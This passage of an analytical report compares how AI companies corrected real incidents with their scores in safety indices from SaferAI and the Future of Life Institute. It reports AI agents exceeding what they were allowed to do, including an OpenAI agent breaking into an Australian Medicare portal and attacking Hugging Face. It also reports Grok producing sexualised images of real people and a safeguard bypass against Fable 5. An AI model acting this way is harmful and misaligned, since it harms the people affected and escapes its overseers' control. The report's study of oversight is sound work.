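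Engineers acted within days of finding a cause. They reversed the change behind the stray characters on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. The routing fix did not reach every server until 18 September, although the problem was listed as resolved in the log on 9 September. On 12 September, Anthropic found that another bug it had marked as resolved also affected an older model, Claude Opus 3, and rolled back the change there too.

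Checking every route matters because an engineer who tested only Amazon's copy would probably have concluded that nothing was wrong. At its worst, the routing bug affected only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The other two bugs did not affect those services.

The bugs made Claude less useful but not obviously dangerous, and Anthropic mostly reversed changes to the software that runs its models, without rolling back the models themselves. But a dangerous fault could be just as hard to find. If a model gave bad medical advice in 1% of answers, but good advice when an engineer repeated the question, the company would face much the same mix of scattered complaints and reassuring test results.

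Anthropic's disclosure was unusually full, and the company promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service. In April, Fortune (2026) reported on another problem that had lasted for weeks, this time with Claude Code, and Anthropic published another post-mortem. The two problems may have had little in common technically, but the second is a reason to doubt that the promised changes had made detection fast.

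### The Grok website stays open

At the end of December 2025, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected 20,000 images that Grok's account generated between 25 December and 1 January. Its report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. The editing feature was new, but xAI had some warning of the risk. The previous summer, it had launched an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Euronews, 2026).

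Complaints from users exposed the problem. By 3 January, Grok's account had posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The post is poor evidence of when xAI itself understood the fault, because the account normally posts the chatbot's own output.

xAI's first restriction came on 9 January, when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images but did not change what the model would produce for those who paid. People could also still use the separate Grok app without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

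On 14 January, X announced wider restrictions to stop Grok undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). The measures seem to have worked fairly well on X itself. AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to less than 10%.

As Matthews (2026) pointed out, the announcement did not mention Grok's own website. X promised to block some of the images only where they were illegal. AI Forensics found that the website and app produced far more explicit pictures than Grok did on X, including full nudity. On 19 January, it was still finding generated images of people who appeared to be minors.

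Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by submitting clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asking it to put the people in sexualised or humiliating poses. They often added that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round on 27 and 28 January. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance. xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what it had changed. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical requests that the reporters gave them.

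In June, WIRED found dozens of highly sexualised creations among public links on Grok's website, including photorealistic images of famous women (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*). Some may have been old images that xAI had failed to remove, so they are weaker evidence about the model than the Reuters tests. Either way, xAI had not cleaned up the website, the route to such images that it left open in January.

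### Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 under orders

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was the fastest of these corrections once it began, and Anthropic did not want to make it. The company had released the model on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify weaknesses in software. The main events, in US Eastern time, were these:

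- On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its findings.
- Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success.
- At 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.
- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using them.
- At 8:50 p.m. Anthropic's status page carried a notice of the suspension.
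- At 9:26 p.m. Amazon's cloud service announced that it was revoking access in all regions at Anthropic's request.
- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the negotiations, relying on unnamed sources on both sides. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order. The two notices survive in copies kept by outage trackers, IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

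Anthropic took under five hours to remove a model that, by its own account, hundreds of millions of people used. That is well within the survey's 12-hour limit for a rollback, though removing a model is simpler than replacing it. Amazon's notice shows that the correction also reached a copy on another company's cloud. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone. A developer with better records of its users could have kept the model available to some of them. Collecting those records would reduce users' privacy, and it is hard to blame Anthropic for not preparing for such an unusual order.

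Sources disagree about whether there was a serious fault to correct. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same weaknesses. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness, which every model Anthropic tested could also do. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders normally ask. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

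The government lifted its controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited longer than Anthropic's direct users for the model to return.

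### An agent in a Medicare portal

In OpenAI's most recent case, an agent running on an unreleased research model got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*).

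OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, about eight weeks after the breach, while reviewing old training and test runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. It took nearly four more weeks to tell anyone in the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch, describes a five-paragraph email that OpenAI sent on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when they met earlier in September.

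OpenAI had already used up most of the time by then, but Australia caused some of the later delay. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September, and did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports on emails and texts that show delays in Canberra.

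The delay mattered because OpenAI could stop the agent, but only the agency could complete the correction by repairing the server. The agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a public page, without an account or password. Unless someone had happened to close that hole, a criminal could have used it at any time over the summer. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

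### Where the scores fit and where they don't

The table lists each case with the closest relevant earlier scores or survey answers. The SaferAI figures are for the criterion on responding to incidents unless marked otherwise. For the Medicare case, the table also includes a grade published after the breach but before OpenAI discovered it.

| Case | Who noticed | Start of fault to detection | Detection to action | How complete | Disclosure | Closest earlier score |
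|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI staff, using internal data and user feedback | About 3 days | Same day | Full rollback in ChatGPT, taking about 24 hours | Short post that week, detailed account on 2 May | No close match; SaferAI's score came later |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Users | About 4 weeks for the first bug, 1 week for the others | A few days | Routing fix finished by 18 September; one model missed at first | Public log, then a post-mortem on 17 September | Summer 2025 survey not returned |
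| Grok, January 2026 | Users and outside researchers | About 9 days or more | 6 days to the first limit, 11 to wider ones | Mostly effective on X; website and app left open | Brief announcements; no answers to Reuters' detailed questions | SaferAI: 50%; Summer 2025 survey: claimed a tested ability to restrict its models worldwide |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Amazon | About 2 days | About a day after Amazon's call; under 5 hours after the order | Suspended for all customers, including on Amazon's cloud | Statement the same day, detailed timeline on 30 June | SaferAI: 50%, and 50% for holding development or deployment |
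| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, during a later review | About 8 weeks | Nearly 4 weeks to tell the government | Unclear | Email to a public inbox on 10 September | SaferAI: below 50%; Future of Life Institute: B- for Information Sharing |

The scores differ most clearly from the real corrections in the cases of OpenAI and xAI. On SaferAI's criterion for incident response, xAI scored 50% and OpenAI scored lower, although OpenAI had already rolled back GPT-4o and published a day-by-day account of the rollback. The rollback could not raise OpenAI's score because Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' frameworks. A few months after OpenAI received that score, xAI handled the Grok images much less well than OpenAI had handled GPT-4o's flattery.

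xAI's survey answer fared no better. When the company needed the worldwide restriction it claimed to have tested, it took six days to introduce a partial one and left two routes open. Perhaps the earlier test covered only X, or perhaps xAI could have closed the other routes in January and chose not to. The tick was misleading as a guide to what would happen, even if it was true.

SaferAI's written comments on xAI were a better guide than its score. SaferAI noted that xAI's framework left every step to the company's discretion, which is close to what users saw in January.

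Similarly, the B- that the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI for Information Sharing did not indicate that the Medicare breach had happened. But in the same edition the institute recommended, among other things, that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it became widespread and commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a danger threshold. The breach may not have involved such a threshold, but it involved an internal model, and the government heard nothing about it for months.

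OpenAI's survey answer matched events even more closely. It left out the item on a 24-hour protocol for reaching government agencies, and two months after the institute published the answer, OpenAI reported the breach by emailing a public inbox. This is only one match, and OpenAI may have skipped the item for other reasons, but it suggests that narrow factual questions are more useful here than broad grades.

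The comparison is less clear for Anthropic. Its 50% for holding development or deployment reflected a policy that mentioned withdrawal only as a last resort, and the company did withdraw Fable 5 only when it had no legal alternative. However, Anthropic had replaced that policy in February, so the score was out of date by June. Any match between its 5% for finding new kinds of risk after release and the four weeks of unnoticed bugs in 2025 is probably a coincidence, because the criterion concerns new threats from a model, not faulty servers.

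The overall grades match the real corrections better. In the institute's Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and xAI a D, and xAI's correction was the least complete of the cases involving a released model. But if the grades were unrelated to performance, xAI would still have come last of the three about a third of the time. A single overall grade also can't show how much a company's performance varies. OpenAI restored an old version of GPT-4o five days after it began releasing the faulty one, but took 84 days to tell Australia about the breach.

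### What the cases leave out

Five incidents at three companies are far too few for a statistical test, and the faults range from flattery to hacking. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developers do not appear. Their absence does not mean they have corrected their models well or had nothing to correct.

A company with hundreds of millions of users will have more incidents, and more people to notice them, than a company with few users. Differences in disclosure also distort incident counts. Suppose two developers each have ten faults in a year. One publishes a post-mortem for every fault, while the other publishes nothing and journalists uncover two. The open developer will look five times worse. Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's slow detection in 2025 comes from Anthropic, and an index that lowered the company's score for that slowness would discourage further post-mortems.

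The most serious gap in the comparison is that it omits faults nobody has noticed and faults a company has kept quiet, so the detection times in the table are probably shorter than the true average. Incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how easily such faults can go unnoticed or unreported. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because another incident had prompted a review. It also failed to notice for some time that an agent was attacking Hugging Face, according to people familiar with the investigation who spoke to the press (iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). By the time it noticed, Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it. Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed a third incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki site, until Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

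### Able to act, and willing to

The two 2025 cases are better evidence of the companies' ability to correct a model than of their willingness, because reversing the change improved the product in both. OpenAI's users were complaining about the flattering model, and Anthropic's customers were paying for answers that had got worse. OpenAI could reverse an update within about a day of deciding to. Anthropic could also reverse a faulty change quickly, but it struggled to identify which change was at fault. OpenAI's willingness is more doubtful before the release, when it went ahead with the update despite its testers' unease.

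The main problem with Grok seems to have been xAI's lack of willingness to correct it. xAI had shown on X that it could greatly reduce the number of sexualised images, and three rival chatbots were refusing nearly identical requests. A technical obstacle may have existed on the separate website, but it would have to explain why Grok was still complying with two-thirds of Reuters' requests at the end of January. Some customers presumably wanted the images, which gave xAI a commercial reason to leave the website alone.

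Fable 5 is the hardest case to judge. Anthropic showed that it could withdraw the model by doing so within hours of receiving the order, but it was unwilling to do so earlier. That unwillingness need not count against it. Fortune (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the government had not told the company of any national security threat before giving it 90 minutes to pull the model. Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. If he was right, an index that rewarded Anthropic for pulling the model at once would reward giving in to a weak case. If officials were right, the company left a dangerous model running for most of a day because it trusted its own safeguards too much.

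A milder response might have suited both sides. Anthropic could have sent all requests about software weaknesses to an older model while it examined Amazon's report, though it is unclear whether the company could have set this up on the Friday. The new classifier does roughly the same thing for a narrower set of requests.

In the Medicare case, the delay over the first eight weeks looks like a failure of ability, because OpenAI could not report a breach it had not found. The delay over the next four weeks looks more like a choice, though perhaps not a cynical one, since a company that reports too early may alarm an agency over something trivial or get the facts wrong. But a short warning in August would have let Services Australia start checking its server while OpenAI kept investigating.

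Companies can make their willingness to correct models easier to judge by stating in advance what would make them act. Anthropic has proposed doing this for jailbreaks, in a scheme it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Anthropic would still judge the severity itself, but outsiders could check its score against the evidence and see whether it responded as promised.

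## Agreement between indices, between editions and within reports

Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in one index and lower in two others. Stelling and colleagues, in their assessment for SaferAI, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition, Meta got a D+ and Google DeepMind a C. Either the assessors looked at different things, or they judged the same things differently. The second would be more worrying for anyone using the scores, because a company's score would then depend on who assessed it and be weak evidence about the company itself.

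### Five companies in common

Only five companies have both a SaferAI percentage and a Future of Life Institute grade. The table includes the institute's Winter 2025 edition because it covers evidence up to 8 November 2025, so its reviewers probably read much the same frameworks as SaferAI did.

| Company | SaferAI total | Institute overall, Winter 2025 | Institute, Safety Frameworks only, Winter 2025 | Institute overall, Summer 2026 |
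|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | 2.55 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | 1.62 | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | 2.45 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.65 |

SaferAI and the institute's Summer 2026 edition rank nine of the ten possible pairs of the five companies in the same order, and SaferAI and the winter edition agree on eight. Most of this agreement comes from Anthropic and OpenAI leading on every measure. The indices are less consistent about the other three companies.

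Investors have had a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares six agencies that rate the same firms and often disagree. It sorts all the agencies' indicators into a common list of categories, then splits the disagreement into three parts. Measurement, where two agencies cover the same topic but judge the firm differently on it, accounted for 56% of the disagreement. Scope, where one agency covers a topic that another leaves out, accounted for 38%, and weight, where agencies attach different importance to the same topic, accounted for only 6%.

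Five AI companies are too few to repeat that calculation, but the same three questions can be asked about Meta and Google DeepMind.

### Scope, weights and measurement

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scope. They read only frameworks, while the other indices also count safety research, model cards and similar work, where Google DeepMind is stronger. Scope probably explains much of the gap in AI Lab Watch. AI Lab Watch's planning category, on which Google DeepMind did far better than Meta, has no close equivalent in SaferAI's criteria.

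Scope explains much less of the disagreement with the Future of Life Institute. In the winter edition, Google DeepMind led Meta by 0.98 overall. It still led by 0.83 in the Safety Frameworks domain alone, which covers the same kind of document as SaferAI's ratings.

In its Summer 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute attributed differences between its framework grades and SaferAI's to the weights its reviewers applied. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally. Google DeepMind scores higher than Meta on only one, risk treatment (27% to 20%). If a reviewer gave risk treatment more than about 34% of the total weight and split the rest evenly among the other three, Google DeepMind would move ahead of Meta.

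So different weights could reverse the order, but they could not easily produce such a large gap. In the winter edition, the panel placed Google DeepMind about nine-tenths of the way from Meta up to OpenAI (Meta 1.62, Google DeepMind 2.45, OpenAI 2.55). The weighting most favourable to Google DeepMind would count only risk treatment, and on SaferAI's marks that would put it about four-tenths of the way up (20%, 27% and 38%, in the same order). The comparison is rough, since letter grades need not rise in proportion to percentages, and a reviewer could also have given extra weight to particular criteria within a dimension.

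Differences in what was measured are the most likely explanation for the rest. The winter panel praised Google DeepMind for extending its framework to manipulation and misaligned models, and for tests that give early warning of dangerous abilities. SaferAI also gave the framework some credit for its coverage, but marked it down for loose wording. Both groups liked Meta's risk modelling, but the panel objected that Meta's framework covered few risks and left unclear who could halt development. Both read the texts competently, but SaferAI assessed how firmly a company had committed itself, while the panel seems to have assessed how well the company had thought about the problem.

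Berg and colleagues also found what they call a rater effect, in which an agency's general opinion of a firm influences the marks it gives that firm on particular topics. A similar effect could have helped Google DeepMind, which has a strong reputation for safety research. The panel's reviewers know which company they are grading, and some grade several domains.

The indices disagree about correction almost entirely because they measure it differently. SaferAI's criterion on responding to incidents and the institute's indicator on major incidents sound alike, and each counts for less than 2% of its index's total if the institute's reviewers weight a domain's indicators equally. But SaferAI's assessors read what a company promises to do after an incident, while the institute's reviewers read what it did after real ones. xAI scored 50% on SaferAI's criterion and an F in the domain that contains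 the institute's indicator. Averaging the two results would hide the most useful information in them, that xAI's promises were better than its record.

### Agreement that is partly borrowed

Agreement between the Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's is less convincing as confirmation for safety frameworks, because the Institute takes the structure of that domain and some of its evidence from SaferAI. In Summer 2025, the Institute gave its reviewers SaferAI's assessment as the evidence to grade.

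If SaferAI's staff overlooked a company's promise to withdraw a model within a day, they would score the company too low. The institute's reviewers might well do the same, since few of them would reread the whole framework to look for something SaferAI had missed. The two low scores would look like independent findings but would come from one mistake.

The institute also uses AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research as evidence for Existential Safety, and adds newer work and companies that the list leaves out. The three indices are therefore not fully independent. Disagreement on frameworks is more informative than agreement because it arises despite the shared evidence.

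### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute says keeping its indicators largely stable lets it track companies' practices over time. Most indicators have stayed the same since Summer 2025, but each edition has changed in ways that could affect a company's grade.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | DeepSeek added; Yoshua Bengio replaced by Dylan Hadfield-Menell; another reviewer absent |
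| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | Alibaba Cloud and two reviewers added; new benchmarks and three indicators on voluntary commitments; background on Chinese regulation |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | Mistral added; new indicators on incidents and military use; two reviewers gone and one new |

Only four reviewers have served on the panel for every edition since the first, in December 2024: Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell and David Krueger. They may not have graded the same domains each time.

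The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 edition counted companies' lobbying on AI laws towards Governance & Accountability, but its winter edition put the equivalent indicator in Information Sharing. The summer reviewers gave lobbying a lot of weight. They credited xAI's chief executive and Anthropic for supporting a Californian safety bill, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against regulation.

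All five companies' governance grades then moved in the direction one would expect from this change alone. Anthropic fell from A- to B- and xAI from C- to D, while OpenAI rose from C- to C+, Google DeepMind from D to C- and Meta from D- to D. The reviewers and evidence were also new, so this change can't be the whole explanation. But a reader might take Anthropic's lower grade to mean that its governance had got worse, when the index had also changed which domain its lobbying counted in.

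The rise in the Chinese companies' scores may have a similar explanation. Z.ai rose from 0.62 to 1.12 and DeepSeek from 0.37 to 1.02 in the winter edition, which was the first to give reviewers a structured account of how Chinese law affects companies' behaviour. Some of the increase probably came from reviewers judging existing practices more fairly, which improves the index but makes the earlier scores a poor baseline.

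Readers can hardly track correction across editions, because the indicator on major incidents exists only in the Summer 2026 edition. The indicator added several lawsuits and deaths to OpenAI's evidence for Current Harms, but OpenAI's grade for that domain rose from C- to C. OpenAI's newer models may have done better on the benchmarks, or the winter reviewers may already have taken the deaths into account, since they had urged the company to do more to prevent suicides.

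### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

The Summer 2026 edition marks OpenAI's overall grade with a downward arrow. The company's score had fallen from 2.31 to 2.28, below the 2.3 boundary for a C+.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change since winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
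| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |

A rough calculation suggests how much a score might vary by chance. The winter edition required at least three reviewers per domain. If domains usually have three or four, each company's overall score is based on about 21 letter grades. If each grade could as easily have been one step higher or lower, for instance a B- or a C instead of a C+, the overall score would typically vary by about 0.06, and the difference between two editions by about 0.08.

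On that assumption, OpenAI's fall of 0.03 is too small to mean anything. If one reviewer had raised the company's grade by a single step in one domain, its overall score would have risen by 0.01 or 0.02, so two such changes would have kept it at a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but it has no arrow because it stayed within the range for a C. xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is much too large to dismiss in this way, and Meta's rise and Z.ai's fall are probably not due to chance alone either.

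The overall score can also hide larger changes in individual domains. OpenAI's grades fell in three domains, rose in two and stayed the same in Safety Frameworks. Its Risk Assessment score was 3.00 in the winter and must have dropped by at least 0.3 to become a C+. Anthropic's score in that domain fell further, from 3.18 to below 2.7, while its overall score hardly moved. The domain grades are more informative than the arrows, but fewer reviewers contribute to each one, so chance affects them more.

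### SaferAI's rounds

Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5 in SaferAI's 2024 round, which is 44% of the maximum, and later scored 34%. We can infer almost nothing about Anthropic from this apparent fall, because SaferAI had changed both its scale and the documents it counted.

Since then SaferAI has aimed to keep its method fixed, which makes later comparisons more useful. When a company revised its framework during the study, the assessors rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' marks for consistency. This let them connect lower marks for Google DeepMind and xAI to particular changes of wording. The Future of Life Institute's panel cannot do this because its reviewers grade whole domains.

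SaferAI updated its ranking in October 2025 and again in July 2026. If the criteria and their weights are the same, a change in a company's result between those dates should mostly reflect changes in its framework. This comparison is more precise than one between the institute's editions, but narrower, because it covers only what companies write.

### Errors in the Summer 2026 edition

Some disagreements occur within a single report. In the institute's Summer 2026 edition, the overall table correctly gives OpenAI a C, but the text beside it gives a C+, which was OpenAI's grade in the previous edition. The error does not affect the grade, but a journalist who quoted the text would report the wrong one.

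The report also says that no company exceeds a C- for Existential Safety, although the highest grade is a D+. The statement is true, since a D+ is lower than a C-, but it suggests that a company received a C-. This wording does not affect any grade either.

Mistakes in the grading sheets are more serious because reviewers use those sheets to decide their grades. One concerns Alibaba Cloud, which did not return the institute's survey, but the sheet on major incidents has answers to the survey's emergency question between the account of Alibaba's AI agent and the entry for Mistral. The respondent claims all five measures, including a tested worldwide rollback and a live drill, in almost the same words as Z.ai's answer in the survey appendix. Z.ai's own entry on the sheet has no such answers, so somebody appears to have put Z.ai's answers in Alibaba's row.

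A reviewer who relied on the sheet could have believed that Alibaba Cloud had the strongest emergency preparations of the nine companies and that Z.ai had reported none. Both companies got a C- for Current Harms. The reviewers' comment that Alibaba "properly addressed" its incident may be unrelated to the misplaced answers. The institute lists incident response among Z.ai's strengths, so at least one person seems to have read the appendix.

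The mistake probably did not change either company's overall letter grade, since both are well inside the range for a D-. It could easily have changed their order, because Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, and one reviewer could reverse that by moving one company one step in one domain. The error also affects the index's most direct evidence on correction.

The same sheet has a smaller error in its DeepSeek entry, which dates a wave of cyberattacks on the company to January 2026 but cites a Reuters report from January 2025. A reviewer might have treated an old incident as a recent one, though it should not have counted for much because it was an attack on DeepSeek's service, not a fault in its model.

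### Two sets of governance scores

SaferAI's paper has a similar problem. Stelling and colleagues give five companies higher scores in their discussion of risk governance than in their tables. Each company's total is the average of its scores on four dimensions, so we can check which figures they used to calculate it.

| Company | Governance score in the discussion | Governance score in the tables | Total using the discussion | Total using the tables | Published total |
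|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39% | 35% | 34.25 | 33.25 | 33% |
| G42 | 42% | 38% | 25.25 | 24.25 | 24% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 24% | 18.75 | 18.00 | 18% |
| xAI | 19% | 16% | 16.75 | 16.00 | 16% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 11% | 20.50 | 20.25 | 20% |

The tables reproduce the published totals for all twelve companies, but the figures in the discussion do not reproduce those for OpenAI, G42, Microsoft and xAI. The result for Google DeepMind is inconclusive. The figures in the discussion may be left over from an earlier round of scoring.

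If the higher figures were correct, OpenAI's total would be 34.25, the same as Anthropic's. The ranking at the top therefore depends on four points in one dimension. Meta leads Google DeepMind by only about one point, and would lose that lead if an assessor marked it at 50% instead of 75% on a single criterion worth 4% of the total. The paper also gives two different marks for how Google DeepMind monitors its safeguards, and the difference between them changes that company's total by half a point.

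Another figure in the paper seems to be wrong. Stelling and colleagues calculate a "peer ceiling" for each dimension from the best mark any company got on each criterion. For risk analysis and evaluation they give a ceiling of 28%, which is also OpenAI's score. But OpenAI did not get the best mark on every criterion in that dimension. For example, it got 10% for describing the level of security its models would need, and G42 got 90%. The ceiling must therefore be higher than 28%, and the overall ceiling, which is the average of the four dimension ceilings, must be higher than the 51% given.

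No company's score depends on the ceiling, but Stelling and colleagues cite its low level to suggest that companies do badly on risk analysis partly because good methods may not exist yet. A higher ceiling would mean that more good practice already exists in the industry for companies to copy. This matters for correction because the risk analysis dimension includes the criterion on holding development or deployment when safeguards fall short.

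### What the averages conceal

The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades, so the published result doesn't show how closely the reviewers agree. A company that gets a C from each of three reviewers has an average of 2.0, and so does a company that gets an A, a C and an F, although the reviewers in the second case disagree about as much as they can.

A statistician would measure agreement by comparing how much reviewers' grades differ for the same company with how much grades differ between companies. That requires every reviewer's grade for every company, which the institute keeps confidential. Confidentiality may make reviewers franker about companies that employ their former students or fund their field. The institute could protect reviewers and still publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain, or a single measure of the grades' spread.

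The 2025 editions print domain scores to two decimal places. Because a given number of reviewers can produce only certain averages, these scores can indicate how many reviewers graded a domain. In Summer 2025, the scores in four of the six domains, including Current Harms and Safety Frameworks, fit two reviewers far better than any other number. If that is right, most of the panel's six members did not grade those domains.

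Two experts with the same evidence about the same company could evidently differ by a full letter grade. When two reviewers graded a domain, we can sometimes work out from their average how far apart they were. Anthropic's 3.7 for governance is possible only if both gave it an A-. Its 2.8 for Current Harms must combine different grades, because no letter is worth 2.8, and the closest pair with that average is a B+ and a C+. In Risk Assessment, the closest pairs are also a full letter apart, with a C+ and a D+ for Google DeepMind's 1.8 and a B- and a C- for OpenAI's 2.2.

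The winter edition's requirement of at least three reviewers was therefore an important improvement. The decimals in its scores are consistent with three reviewers for Current Harms and four for Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks. The Summer 2026 edition gives only letter grades for the domains, so outsiders can no longer infer the number of reviewers this way.

### What outsiders could test

SaferAI has not reported a test of whether independent scorers agree, but its published reasoning makes it possible for others to run one. Two people could independently score the criteria using the same frameworks and checklists, without seeing SaferAI's marks. They could then compare their marks with each other's and with SaferAI's, and use the published weights to calculate how much any differences would change the totals.

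Repeating all the scoring would take 780 scores. To check agreement on correction, it would be enough to repeat the four criteria on holding deployment, checking safeguards, finding new risks and responding to incidents, which makes 48 scores for the twelve companies. The scorers of the Foundation Model Transparency Index agreed on most of their first scores, but they had only two marks to choose from. With seven marks, exact agreement would almost certainly be lower, and it would be more useful to know how often two scorers differed by more than one step.

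Such a test might find that people agree well on whether a framework mentions an incident plan but badly on whether the plan is any good. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) tries to address this difficulty. It proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria: credibility, robustness, feasibility, compliance, empowerment, transparency and external scrutiny. These are closer to what a reader wants to know than a checklist of contents. A company's framework could include every item on SaferAI's list and still be impossible for its staff to carry out, which the feasibility criterion is meant to catch.

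With broad criteria, two graders may have different ideas of what "robust" means. Stelling and colleagues make this objection, and say that broad criteria don't specify which practices would satisfy them. They expect frameworks that do well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics too. That is plausible, but testing it would require grading the same frameworks both ways, and they describe their rubric as proposed and not yet applied.

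Alaga and colleagues also suggest three ways to use their rubric, including a survey and a Delphi study. In a survey, many people grade the frameworks separately. In a Delphi study, experts grade alone, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and then grade again. Either would suit the Future of Life Institute's panel, because organisers could publish the spread of grades without naming anyone. With a Delphi study, they could also see whether graders disagreed because some had missed evidence or because they differed about what matters. Discussion should resolve the first kind of disagreement but probably not the second.

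The remaining method is an audit, which gives graders access to information inside the company. Surveys and Delphi studies can make grades more consistent, but graders would still be working from documents the company chose to publish.

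## Audits, tested drills and legally required reports

An auditor can ask for material that a company never publishes, such as the log of its last rollback or the notes from an emergency drill. Few companies have promised anyone such access. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve developers they assessed 0% for involving internal auditors. The Future of Life Institute counts third-party audit commitments among Anthropic's strengths, but found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". It urges Google DeepMind and Meta to arrange audits.

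### What auditors look at now

Anthropic has committed to outside reviews of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether those procedures worked. A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a plan for restricting access to a model and that the right people had approved it, without having to check how long a restriction took or whether it reached every customer.

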